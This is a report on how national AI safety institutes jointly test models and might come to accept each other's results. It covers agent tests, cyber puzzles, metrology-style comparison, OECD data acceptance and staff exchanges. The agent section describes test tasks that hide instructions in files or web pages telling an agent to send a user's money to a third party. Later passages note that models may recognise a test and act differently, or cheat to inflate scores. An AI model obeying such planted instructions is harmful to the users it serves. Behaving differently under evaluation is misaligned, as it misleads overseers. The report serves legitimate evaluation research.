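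Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. But the more closely testers adapt a prompt to each culture, the more its versions differ, which makes scores harder to compare across languages. The researchers acknowledge this and say that equivalence would be hard to achieve even if testers rewrote every prompt from scratch.

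### Agents that leak data or help with fraud

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools, such as e-mail or a web browser, to carry out a task in several steps. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the tests on data leaks and fraud, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise as the largest that members have run. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) dates the exercise's publication to 17 July 2025.

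For the tests on data leaks and fraud, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent used a larger closed model and the other a smaller open-weight one. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as someone else's chat history. In others, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a third party. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to get wrong. In one, the user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password. All the tools were simulations, so the agents could not do any real damage.

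Singapore again ran the main tests on Moonshot. France and Kenya contributed tasks, including ten on fraud that Kenya wrote for the exercise. Six members translated the material and rated the results, and three of them also checked Singapore's ratings in English. France tried a different model and a different prompt for the judge. Korea varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also compared models of different sizes, and the larger ones generally did better, with one exception in the fraud tests.

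The raters passed an average of 46% of the larger model's attempts and 23% of the smaller one's. The best result in any language was about 57%, whereas the highest rates in the previous exercise reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

The pass rate reflects competence as well as safety, so a failed attempt does not necessarily mean that the agent did something dangerous. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused to do it or could not operate the tools. In English, agents were unable to carry out roughly 30% of the innocent tasks.

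Lack of competence can also make an agent look safer than it is. The Canadian team found that hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. If so, the models will become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it. The French team recommended examining pass rates by task type, which would help distinguish safety from lack of competence.

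This time the institutes used two judge models. On average, they disagreed with the human raters on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as innocent. The human raters also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The pass rates in the report also vary a little. The larger model's rate in English is 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter.

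Many of the other problems came from the simulation. The imitation of GitHub, a site for sharing code, did not support a common search format that agents kept using. Some agents copied out a hidden instruction as ordinary text, so the attack did not really test them. In at least seven English attempts, the agent's output showed signs that it had recognised the simulation. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the task relied on, which could break the tool. The judge's first prompt described only ways to fail, and the judge flagged some successful attempts as failures until the testers rewrote the prompt.

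### Which settings matter in a cyber test

The British-led tests examined which differences in method change a score, a question the pilot had left open. The UK, Australia and the European AI Office gave two open models hacking puzzles, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text. They took 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode, another benchmark. All three bodies started from the same settings, with ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. They then divided up the work of testing variations in temperature, token limit, prompts and tools. Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse the results.

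Most of the variations made little difference. Seah and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting. In one comparison, the two models solved 67.5% and 56.5% of the Intercode puzzles but only 10.5% and 8.2% of the Cybench ones. Doubling the token limit had almost no effect. One of the models had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. Running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty. When the testers removed a tool, the models usually worked around this, for instance by running the same commands through another tool.

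These findings suggest which settings need the most care when institutes want comparable scores. They may not hold for other models, because Seah's group tested only two. The group warns that a low token limit could make a more capable model look weaker than it is.

High temperature did lower one model's score, but the report is inconsistent about which one. In the detailed results it is Model E, whose average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. In the key findings it is Model F, and the British summary repeats this. The labels in the key findings are probably swapped. The mistake does little harm because the report only advises finding the best settings for each model separately. Still, it shows that errors can survive in a report even when several institutes work on it.

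Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a download that the test machine could not reach, and neither model solved it in ten attempts. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models lacked the skill. Seah and colleagues think that more capable models would probably have found other ways to solve the affected puzzles, but they acknowledge that the faults may have lowered the scores.

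Adan and colleagues found no later exercise that the Network had published.

### How shared software carries a method

The pilot used two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect. Such platforms send questions to a model, handle errors and record the results. UK AISI made Inspect open source ahead of the May 2024 Seoul summit, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

It is also a practical way to pass a method from one institute to another, because code has to specify details that a written description can leave out. Suppose an institute writes that it asked a model to reason step by step and then scored the final answer. A partner repeating the test still has to decide how long the answer may be and how to find the final answer in the text. In the pilot, the institutes' maths scores differed because of those choices.

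If the first institute publishes its test as code for Inspect, the partner can download it, connect a model, and run the same tasks with the same prompts, tools, limits and scoring. If the results differ, the two can compare their logs to see where the runs diverged. The partner can also change one setting and keep the rest fixed. The cyber tests in the third exercise worked much like this. The British institute suggested code that translated the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard format, and the three testing bodies checked that their set-ups matched before varying them.

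The participants used a version of Cybench that came from code the American centre had published, so the US supplied part of the method without taking part in the exercise. This type of integration may be the easiest to maintain when relations between governments are poor, since nobody has to send staff or sign an agreement.

Shared code spreads mistakes as easily as good practice. If a puzzle has the wrong file name, every institute that runs it will get the same misleading failures. Shared code also does not control everything that affects a score. Hosting companies may run the same model differently, and some use a compressed version that performs worse. Tests that rely on human judgement also need raters to agree on what counts as harmful, which software cannot ensure.

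### Tests by two institutes

Pairs of institutes have also tested models together outside the Network's exercises. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each developer gave them access for a limited period before release, as described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

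NIST called the Claude tests "joint", but *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), from the regulatory news service MLex, called them parallel and quoted a description of them as "separate but complementary". The tests covered biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities. On the five-degree scale, they are closer to coordinating separate work than to using common methods.

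Singapore and South Korea combined the two approaches in 2026. During the third exercise, members had noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The two institutes followed this up in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), using 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee, and five categories of leak. They agreed on the main features of the agent's supporting software and on how to score the results. Each then built its own test environment to see whether the environment affected the findings.

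This is a good design for a pair of institutes, because a leak that both find is unlikely to come from a quirk in one environment. If only one finds it, the shared software and scoring rules leave fewer possible explanations for the difference. In the Network's tests on data leaks, by contrast, nearly everyone worked from results that Singapore had produced on a single platform.

### From consensus to guidance

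The members began to turn this experience into common rules at their meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The AI Security Institute lists eight points of agreement, several of which fit the problems that the exercises had exposed:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
- They should match the model's settings to that purpose.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
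- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should take steps to make results valid, which includes reporting how uncertain they are.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.
- They should describe each test separately in their reports.
- They should present the main findings in a way that non-specialists can understand.

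Few evaluators would disagree with any of these eight points, and an institute could accept them all without changing how it scores answers.

The members did not settle how much evaluators should publish about dangerous capabilities, or what to test first when resources are limited. They were unsure whether a test needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. They disagreed on how flexible a standard report template should be. They also had no agreed way to test whole AI systems, which include the software around a model, as opposed to models alone.

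Three members have since published their own answers, which the AI Security Institute summarised in July 2026. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive details such as test data on biological weapons or successful jailbreak methods. France's institute recommended first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, and then starting with quick, cheap tests. Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. Other members have not necessarily adopted these papers.

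The American centre strongly influenced the guidance, although it was absent from the third exercise. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the San Diego consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts" (CAISI was the centre's abbreviation at the time), and gave the centre's draft guide to automated benchmark tests (NIST AI 800-2) as an example. The Network's best-practice document of July 2026 refers readers to the same draft for many of the details.

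### What the July 2026 document recommends

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the use of existing benchmarks in tests where software, often another language model, scores the answers. It gives advice to third-party evaluators but does not oblige the institutes themselves to follow it.

The Network recommends that evaluators first write down why they are running a test and exactly what they want to measure. "Good at science" is too vague, while "able to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough to limit what anyone can claim from the results. Evaluators should then justify their choice of benchmark, look at individual questions, check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model may have seen the answers in training. The pilot's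 maths and reading tests would probably have failed the difficulty check if the institutes had wanted to compare models.

The next step is the protocol, which covers everything from the wording of prompts to the method of scoring. The document offers a sensible answer to the pilot's problem with the reading test. Every model should be scored the same way, but prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. By this standard, the British and Singaporean reading scores were not estimates of Llama's best performance, and there was no reason to expect them to match the American one.

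The guidance on elicitation is the most detailed. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score goes up may end up with a prompt that works only on those particular questions. The Network calls a failure to guard against this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets:

1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand.
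2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for improving prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators do not look at until they run the final test.

The percentages are a rule of thumb and would work poorly for small benchmarks. They would leave only about 16 to 24 of the 79 Intercode puzzles for the final test, so a single puzzle would change the score by 4 to 6 percentage points. The Network notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more than the percentages. An institute with a small benchmark may have too few tasks to both tune its prompt well and measure the score precisely.

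Evaluators should also record their settings, including the temperature, the company hosting the model, and whether its safeguards were on or off. The document refers them to newer British work on cyber tests which, according to its title, found higher success rates with larger budgets. This corrects the third exercise, in which extra tokens hardly helped. If a language model scores the answers, evaluators should compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, given the judges' error rates in the second and third exercises.

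When they run the test, evaluators should start with a small part of it, keep the full logs, and note which versions of the model and the code they used. They should expect to find bugs, and should look for them throughout by reading transcripts, especially of failed attempts. The document describes several things to watch for:

- A model may find the answers online or in files left in the test environment.
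- It may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test.
- A hosting company may be running a degraded version, which evaluators can sometimes detect by comparing their early results with the developer's published scores.

The Network points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires some of this. Under the code, evaluations must be reproducible and demonstrably valid, both within the test and beyond it.

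The document does not explain how to build a new test, and it excludes tests of safeguards, tests that need expert judgement, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. It also excludes propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than what it can do. Agents are outside its scope too, although the Network says that much of the advice applies to them. In effect, the institutes have written down common practice for the type of test they ran in the pilot. The document does not directly cover the second exercise, which tested safeguards, or the third, which tested agents.

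The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results. This probably made agreement easier, since a regulator and an advisory body may need to draw different conclusions from the same score. But even if two institutes follow the guidance exactly, a government that receives their reports will still need to know whether they mean the same thing by "dangerous". The members plan to agree on further best practices, particularly for agents.

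## How laboratories elsewhere came to accept each other's measurements

Mutual recognition is an agreement to accept another body's test results without repeating the test. It is different from using the same method. Two institutes can follow all of the Network's guidance and still each insist on running their own test, because neither has promised to rely on the other's result. In the Network's pilot, three institutes ran the same maths benchmark, but none agreed to accept the others' scores. Conversely, two laboratories can weigh an object with different equipment and accept each other's figure, provided both have shown how large their errors are likely to be.

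An institute that accepts a partner's result instead of checking it needs good evidence that the partner is competent. National measurement institutes get that evidence mainly by comparing results, while chemical safety regulators get it by controlling how laboratories work.

### National measurement institutes

A national measurement institute keeps a country's standards for quantities such as mass and length, and calibrates other people's instruments against them. NIST does this for the United States. A manufacturer that exports weighing scales needs foreign customers to trust a calibration certificate from home. In October 1999, institutes from 38 countries signed an arrangement in Paris to accept each other's standards and certificates. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) had drawn it up, and the text of CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards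 and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) sets out a procedure with roughly five steps:

1. Committees of specialists choose "key comparisons" that test the main techniques in each field. In a typical one, the participating institutes all measure the same object.
2. The committee derives a reference value from the results and works out its uncertainty.
3. It then publishes each institute's "degree of equivalence", which consists of two numbers: the distance between the institute's result and the reference value, and the uncertainty of that distance at a 95% level of confidence.
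4. Each institute declares what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. Other institutes in its region review the declaration and the institute's system for assuring quality, and may visit the laboratory.
5. Capabilities that pass this review go into a public database, and the signatories recognise certificates that fall within them.

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) runs the database, and its *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* page listed 262 participants, 1,290 key comparisons and 26,448 accepted capabilities in November 2026. Among the latest additions, Austria and Slovakia had compared their 20 kg mass standards, and Italy and Portugal had compared how they calibrate hydrometers, which measure the density of liquids. Institutes don't have to take part in every comparison. Regional groups run their own, and a few institutes take part in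 both the regional and the worldwide rounds, which links the two sets of results. AI safety institutes differ widely in size, and their network could use the same method.

Recognition under the arrangement applies to each type of measurement separately. When signatories accept that a partner can calibrate 20 kg weights to a stated uncertainty, they are not also endorsing its work on voltage. An institute can fail a comparison and remain in the arrangement. If its result stays too far from the reference value and nobody can explain why, the deviation is recorded in the database, and the institute must either withdraw the service or state a larger uncertainty.

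Directors sign the arrangement with their governments' approval, but it is not a treaty, has no binding legal effect and does not necessarily extend to a country's regulators. The institute that makes a measurement remains wholly responsible for it, and any signatory can leave on six months' notice. AI safety institutes, most of which can only advise, could probably sign something similar without new laws.

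AI safety and evaluation bodies might find the pace harder to accept. *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page from AIST, the Japanese research institute responsible for measurement standards, dates the arrangement's entry into force to January 2005, more than five years after the signing. Until then, the signatories used provisional results from comparisons going back to about 1988.

### Deciding whether two results disagree

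A gap between two results means little until one knows how large a gap chance alone would produce. Laboratories often divide the gap by its uncertainty:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. Each expanded uncertainty is twice the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a result. The combined uncertainty corresponds to a confidence interval of about 95%. A value of E above 1 indicates that the results disagree. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a 2024 leaflet for analytical laboratories, describes the version that compares one laboratory's result with an assigned value and notes that calibration laboratories often use it.

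Suppose institute A gives a model 100 hacking tasks and it solves 62. Institute B gives the same model 100 other tasks of the same kind and it solves 48. The standard error of a success rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.9 percentage points for A and 5.0 for B. Doubling these gives expanded uncertainties of 9.7 and 10.0 points, which combine to 13.9. E is the 14-point difference divided by 13.9, or about 1.0, which is borderline. The tests are too small to show whether the institutes found different things.

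If each institute had used 400 tasks and found the same rates, the uncertainties would have halved and E would have been about 2.0, a clear disagreement. Each institute would need about 800 tasks to detect a gap of 5 percentage points when success rates are near 50%, whereas the third exercise had 40 puzzles from Cybench.

Two equally good institutes will exceed the threshold of 1 by chance about one time in twenty. Ten institutes form 45 pairs, so about two pairs would appear to disagree even if nobody had made a mistake. An institute can also get a low E by measuring imprecisely. With only 25 tasks each, A and B would have an E of about 0.5, but that would be weak evidence that their measurements agree.

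The formula also assumes that the two samples are independent, which they are not if both institutes use the same tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores and an easy one raises both. The institutes then need to compare the outcomes task by task. Suppose A and B ran the same 100 tasks and got the same outcome on 80 of them. Of the other 20, the model solved 17 only in A's test and 3 only in B's. The totals can still be 62 and 48, but the expanded uncertainty of the difference falls from 13.9 points to 8.5, and E rises to about 1.6, which turns a borderline result into a fairly clear disagreement.

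If the margins that the British and American teams reported in the pilot are standard errors, the simple formula gives an E of about 1.0 for the 1.6-point gap between their maths scores. But both teams used the same questions, so the correct value is probably higher, and the teams would have to match up the answers to find out. The same calculation gives 9.4 for the reading test, though the formula could not have revealed the cause of the discrepancy.

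Even with the right formula, institutes have to decide what they are estimating. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) offers a statistical framework for this. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the particular questions in a benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because it includes the variation from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

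Institutes that only want to know whether their set-ups agree on a fixed set of tasks should use the narrower measure, because the usual standard error, as in the example of A and B, would overstate their uncertainty and could hide a real difference. Institutes that want to tell a government how well a model hacks should use the wider measure.

Keller's team tested the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks. The models averaged about 83% on two groups of tasks, but the uncertainty in those averages had different sources. Models were fairly consistent when they repeated a question about a table of data, but did much better on some of these questions than on others. They were less consistent when they repeated a logic question. An evaluator with money for more testing should add more table questions, and would gain more from repeated runs on the logic questions.

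### Chemical safety tests

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in several countries has to convince each country's regulator that the pesticide is safe. Testing one new active ingredient costs about €21.5 million, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, so it is expensive to repeat tests because a regulator rejects foreign results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has had a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data since 1981 to prevent this repetition.

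Unlike the measurement institutes, chemical regulators prescribe the method. Laboratories must follow the OECD's common test guidelines and observe "good laboratory practice", which OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes as quality standards for running a test facility and for performing and reporting studies. If a laboratory does both, regulators in the other countries have to accept its data.

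Each country has an authority that inspects its own laboratories. Under the OECD's system, a team of inspectors from other countries evaluates each national programme on site every ten years, so that foreign governments have reason to trust its inspections. The Swiss programme was evaluated in November 2024, and the Swiss Notification Authority reported the following year that it had passed. Countries do not have to accept data from a country whose programme has not passed. A government with good reason for doubt can also ask about a particular laboratory, and companies can tell the OECD when a regulator refuses a study that it should have accepted.

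The system now covers all 38 OECD members and seven other countries, including India, Brazil and Singapore. The underlying decisions are legally binding, so its members have given up more freedom than the measurement institutes have. But they have agreed only to accept each other's data; each country still sets its own level of protection, and two regulators can read the same study and reach opposite decisions about a pesticide. The European AI Office and the American centre could, in principle, share test results on the same terms, despite their conflicting mandates.

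The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its chemical safety programme saves a net €309 million or more a year. About two-thirds of the gross savings come from pesticide tests that companies do not have to repeat. The programme costs governments, industry and the OECD about €8 million a year, mostly for staff and meetings. The OECD also estimates that the programme spares more than 32,000 laboratory animals in tests of new industrial chemicals.

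The estimate comes from the OECD, which runs the programme, and depends on a guess about how much data countries would reject without it. Based on industry surveys, the OECD assumed that a second country would reject 30% of the data on industrial chemicals and 35% of the data on new pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants). If the real rates were half as high, the net savings would still be about €150 million. The OECD also left out some benefits, such as earlier sales, so the true savings could be higher. The exact sum is uncertain, but the estimate would have to be far too high for the programme to be a bad investment.

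### A model is not a kilogram

Several recent works argue that AI evaluation needs measurement practices like the ones these laboratories use. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the field to a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and suggests that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. *Reality Check* (2025) says that metrology, the science of measurement, offers ways to estimate the combined uncertainty from several sources of random and systematic error.

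All this supports the diagnosis, but the laboratories' remedy is less certain to work for AI because it relies on features of physical objects that models lack.

A steel weight has very nearly the same mass in Vienna and Bratislava, but a developer can update a hosted model between two institutes' tests, so that they measure different things under one name. An unchanged model can also answer the same prompt differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this happens even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Two institutes could then agree closely on a score that is weak evidence of how the model behaves with real users.

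Institutes could solve part of this problem by comparing their methods on an open-weight model, since each can keep an identical copy. This would work like a key comparison, which uses a weight to test the laboratories that measure it. An institute that got the expected result on the open-weight model would give its partners some reason to trust its work on a closed model they could not test. The inference weakens as the closed model becomes more capable, because a team that knows how to get the best out of last year's model may fail with this year's.

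The lack of a reference value is harder to overcome. CIPM's arrangement allows some comparisons without one, but their results show only how far each pair of institutes differs. AI safety institutes could do the same, but pairwise agreement would not reveal an error they all share. They could also declare the average of their results to be the reference value. Measurement institutes do something similar even for the kilogram, and BIPM currently uses an agreed "consensus value" when it calibrates standards. But measurement institutes all accept a definition of the kilogram that they can try to realise independently, while "ability to carry out a cyber-attack" has no such definition, so an average of AI safety institutes' scores might be an average of different quantities.

 

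Averaging has another drawback in tests of what a model can do at its best. Errors in laboratory measurements can go in either direction, so the average of several good measurements is usually better than any one of them. Weak elicitation, however, can only make a model's score too low. If A gets 62% from a model and B gets 48% on the same tasks, the average of 55% is not a useful estimate of what the model can do. Apart from chance and mistakes, the model can do at least what A got it to do, and B should find out what it missed.

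Simply taking the highest score could overstate the model's ability, because cheating by the model, an over-tuned prompt or luck may have inflated it. If ten institutes each gave 100 fresh tasks to a model whose true success rate was 50%, the highest of their ten scores would average about 58%. The institutes would need to read the transcripts behind the best result and repeat it on new tasks before relying on it.

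Mutual recognition would therefore have to treat positive and negative findings differently. If a partner reports that a model completed an attack, an institute can check the logs and accept the finding with little trust in the partner. Accepting a report that the model could not complete the attack requires trusting the partner's skill in eliciting the model's capabilities. Negative findings are therefore riskier to accept second-hand, and they are also the findings that might reassure a government about a release.

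A mass standard lasts for decades with care, but an AI benchmark loses its value once models solve nearly all of it or have seen the answers in training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme from July 2026 in which NIST tries to slow this down by testing models on data that developers cannot see. Hidden questions last longer, but partner institutes cannot spot a mistake, like the wrong file name in the third exercise's hacking puzzle, if the questions are hidden from them too.

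### What the institutes could adopt

The statistical part of the laboratories' system needs the least change for AI institutes to use. Without a reference value or a new law, institutes can publish an uncertainty with every score, agree in advance how large a gap counts as a disagreement, and compare results task by task when they share tasks.

A public database of accepted capabilities could also work if its entries were narrow and had expiry dates. An entry might list an institute as able to run a certain type of hacking test on models up to a certain level of capability, with a stated uncertainty, until the end of the following year. A five-year start like the measurement institutes' would be far too slow. Two institutes could begin with one test and one open-weight model, then let others join through a member that had already taken part, much as the regional comparisons do.

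The OECD's approach may suit closed models better, because it relies on checking how a laboratory works and does not require the thing being tested to stay the same. For an AI safety institute, good laboratory practice would mean the kind of record-keeping that the Network already recommends to outside evaluators. But the Network has no inspectors to check whether its own members keep such records, and no power to make one member accept another's results.

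Peer review could fill some of that gap. Visitors from a partner institute could read the transcripts of failed runs, rerun a sample of tasks and try to beat the host's best score with their own prompts. Trying to beat the score would be the most useful, since it tests the host's elicitation, on which a negative finding depends. The visits would have to be much more frequent than the OECD's ten-year cycle, which would miss several generations of models. They would also take up the time of evaluators, whose shortage makes recognition attractive.

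## Exchanging staff between institutes

A peer reviewer who tries to beat a partner's best score has to spend time inside the partner's institute. Longer stays could also help staff share skills that are hard to write down, such as recognising when a model has failed because of a weak prompt. Governments have discussed such stays in their agreements since April 2024, but there is no public evidence that any institute has lent an evaluator to another.

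### Four kinds of posting

"Staff exchange" can mean anything from a two-day workshop to a two-year job. The table gives the usual terms of four arrangements, though a written agreement can change any of these terms. A rotation here is one of a planned series of postings that an employer uses to develop its staff.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who gives orders | Who appraises | What the person may see |
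|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | Home institute | Home institute | Home institute | Whatever the host decides to show |
| Liaison post | Home institute | Home institute | Home institute | Whatever the two bodies have agreed to share |
| Secondment | Home, host or both | Host | Usually home, with a report from the host | What the task requires, within clearance and nationality rules |
| Rotation | Home, host or both | Host | Both, and some employers count the posting towards promotion | Same as for a secondment |

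A liaison official represents the home institute, while a secondee works for the host. The difference matters most when the two institutes disagree, for example over whether to publish a finding. A liaison official would then argue the home institute's case, but a secondee would be expected to follow the host's decision.

### What the institutes have promised

The UK and the US signed the first agreement on 1 April 2024. According to *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's summary of the memorandum, the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and "explore personnel exchanges".

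The publicity was bolder, and someone who read only the headlines could have thought that an exchange scheme already existed. A subheading in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* lists "expert personnel exchanges" as a way to build shared capabilities, although the text below it returns to "exploring" them. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to "enable expert talent transfers".

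The UK and Canada went further the following month. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) commits both countries to putting measures in place "to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments" and to sharing computing resources. The British institute would also share its priority access to a national computing facility with its Canadian counterpart for joint research. The web page introducing the agreement mentions "a new secondments initiative". Canada had not yet given many details of its institute, which had hardly any staff to exchange.

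In September 2025, the UK and the US again addressed staff exchanges, this time in a wider technology agreement. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* includes "exchanging talent between the Institutes", without the qualifier "explore". But the agreement is not legally binding, commits neither government to spend money, and takes effect only alongside substantive progress on a separate trade deal.

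The US suspended its technology agreement with the UK in December because trade talks were moving slowly, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. The plan to lend a few evaluators had therefore come to depend on a trade dispute over food regulation and other issues. The two governments tentatively resumed work in February 2026, starting with nuclear power. RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, relayed a Financial Times report that the AI part was not advancing.

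Later agreements are more cautious about staff exchanges. In May 2026, the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* promised that a memorandum with Australia would "open the door to staff exchanges". The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists shared information, joint research and support for the Network, but not staff exchanges. The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a memorandum in July. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) says it covers information and regular consultations, and also doesn't mention staff exchanges.

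The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they committed to regular exchanges of information about frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, but they are only "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". This is weaker than the 2024 promise to put measures in place. The 2024 agreement probably did not produce a working secondment scheme, since the renewal does not mention one.

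### Signs that anyone has moved

No member of the Network has published how many staff it has sent to or received from another institute. The nearest documented event is a workshop, which counts as a visit in the table's terms. Akinai (2026), in *Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes hold first joint technical meeting*, reports that about 30 people from Japan and Korea met on 8 and 9 October 2026 and that the Korean side presented its work on red-teaming models that handle more than text.

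A funding scheme may have moved some researchers between the UK and Canada. techUK (2024), a trade association, mentions a February 2024 notice offering AI safety researchers in either country funding for a temporary stay in the other. However, the scheme was for researchers in general, and a visit by a university scientist does not connect the two institutes' testing teams.

British recruitment records give partial evidence on secondments. The UK's Civil Service Commission, which regulates hiring by government departments, publishes some senior appointments made without open competition. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) covers reports from April to September 2025 and includes 15 people at the AI institute. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments, and none was a secondee. The list also includes 18 secondees at other public bodies, 12 of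 them lawyers at the competition authority.

The list would miss junior secondees, people whose names the government withheld, and anyone the institute had lent abroad, so it cannot prove that no exchange happened. The institute's former department didn't keep a central count either. In March 2025, a minister who was asked about secondees from an advisory firm told Parliament that the department held secondment data only by business unit, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). A short, unannounced exchange could easily have left no public record.

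### Too few people to lend

The simplest explanation for the lack of exchanges is that most institutes can't spare anyone. *AI safety evaluation staff* (2026), a report from the South Korean business newspaper Edaily, put the number of evaluation staff at 200 in the UK, 34 in the US and six in South Korea. The countries may count staff differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. If South Korea lent one evaluator to London for a year, it would lose a sixth of its evaluation staff for that time.

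Recruitment is difficult even for the largest institute, the AI Security Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it pays less than the private sector, although they think it has attracted top technical talent anyway. Its advertisement for a director, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500 a year. Hiring speed is also a problem, because the people the institute wants are used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

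The Civil Service Commission and the institute dealt with this through "class approvals". Normally a department needs the Commission's approval for each senior appointment made without open competition. Under a class approval, the Commission sets the types of job and the selection method in advance, and the institute can then fill several posts without asking again. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute reports its appointments to the Commission. The Commission began with a few posts, allowed more as the institute's reporting improved, and has since extended class approvals to other organisations.

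Fixed-term contracts help an institute hire people but make it harder to lend them. An evaluator on a 24-month contract who spends a year at the institute in Ottawa is away for half the contract, and may have no post to return to if the secondment runs late. An institute that wants to take part in exchanges would need either some permanent evaluators or contracts it can extend by the length of a secondment.

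Pay can also cause problems. If the home institute keeps paying a salary set for a cheaper city, the secondee may be unable to afford rent in London or San Francisco. If the host pays its own rates, the secondee may take a large pay cut on returning home. The usual compromise is that the home institute keeps paying the salary and the host adds an allowance for living costs.

### Legal routes for lending staff

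Governments already have legal instruments for lending staff, but they designed most of them for moves within one country or within the EU.

| Instrument | Whom it can move | Pay and length | Limit for AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff between federal agencies and state, local or tribal governments, universities, and some research centres and non-profits | The two sides agree how to divide the cost; up to two years, with a possible extension of two more | Excludes companies and foreign governments |
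| US interagency detail | Federal employees between agencies | The borrowing agency normally reimburses the lender | Domestic only |
| UK loan | Civil servants between departments | By agreement between departments | Domestic only |
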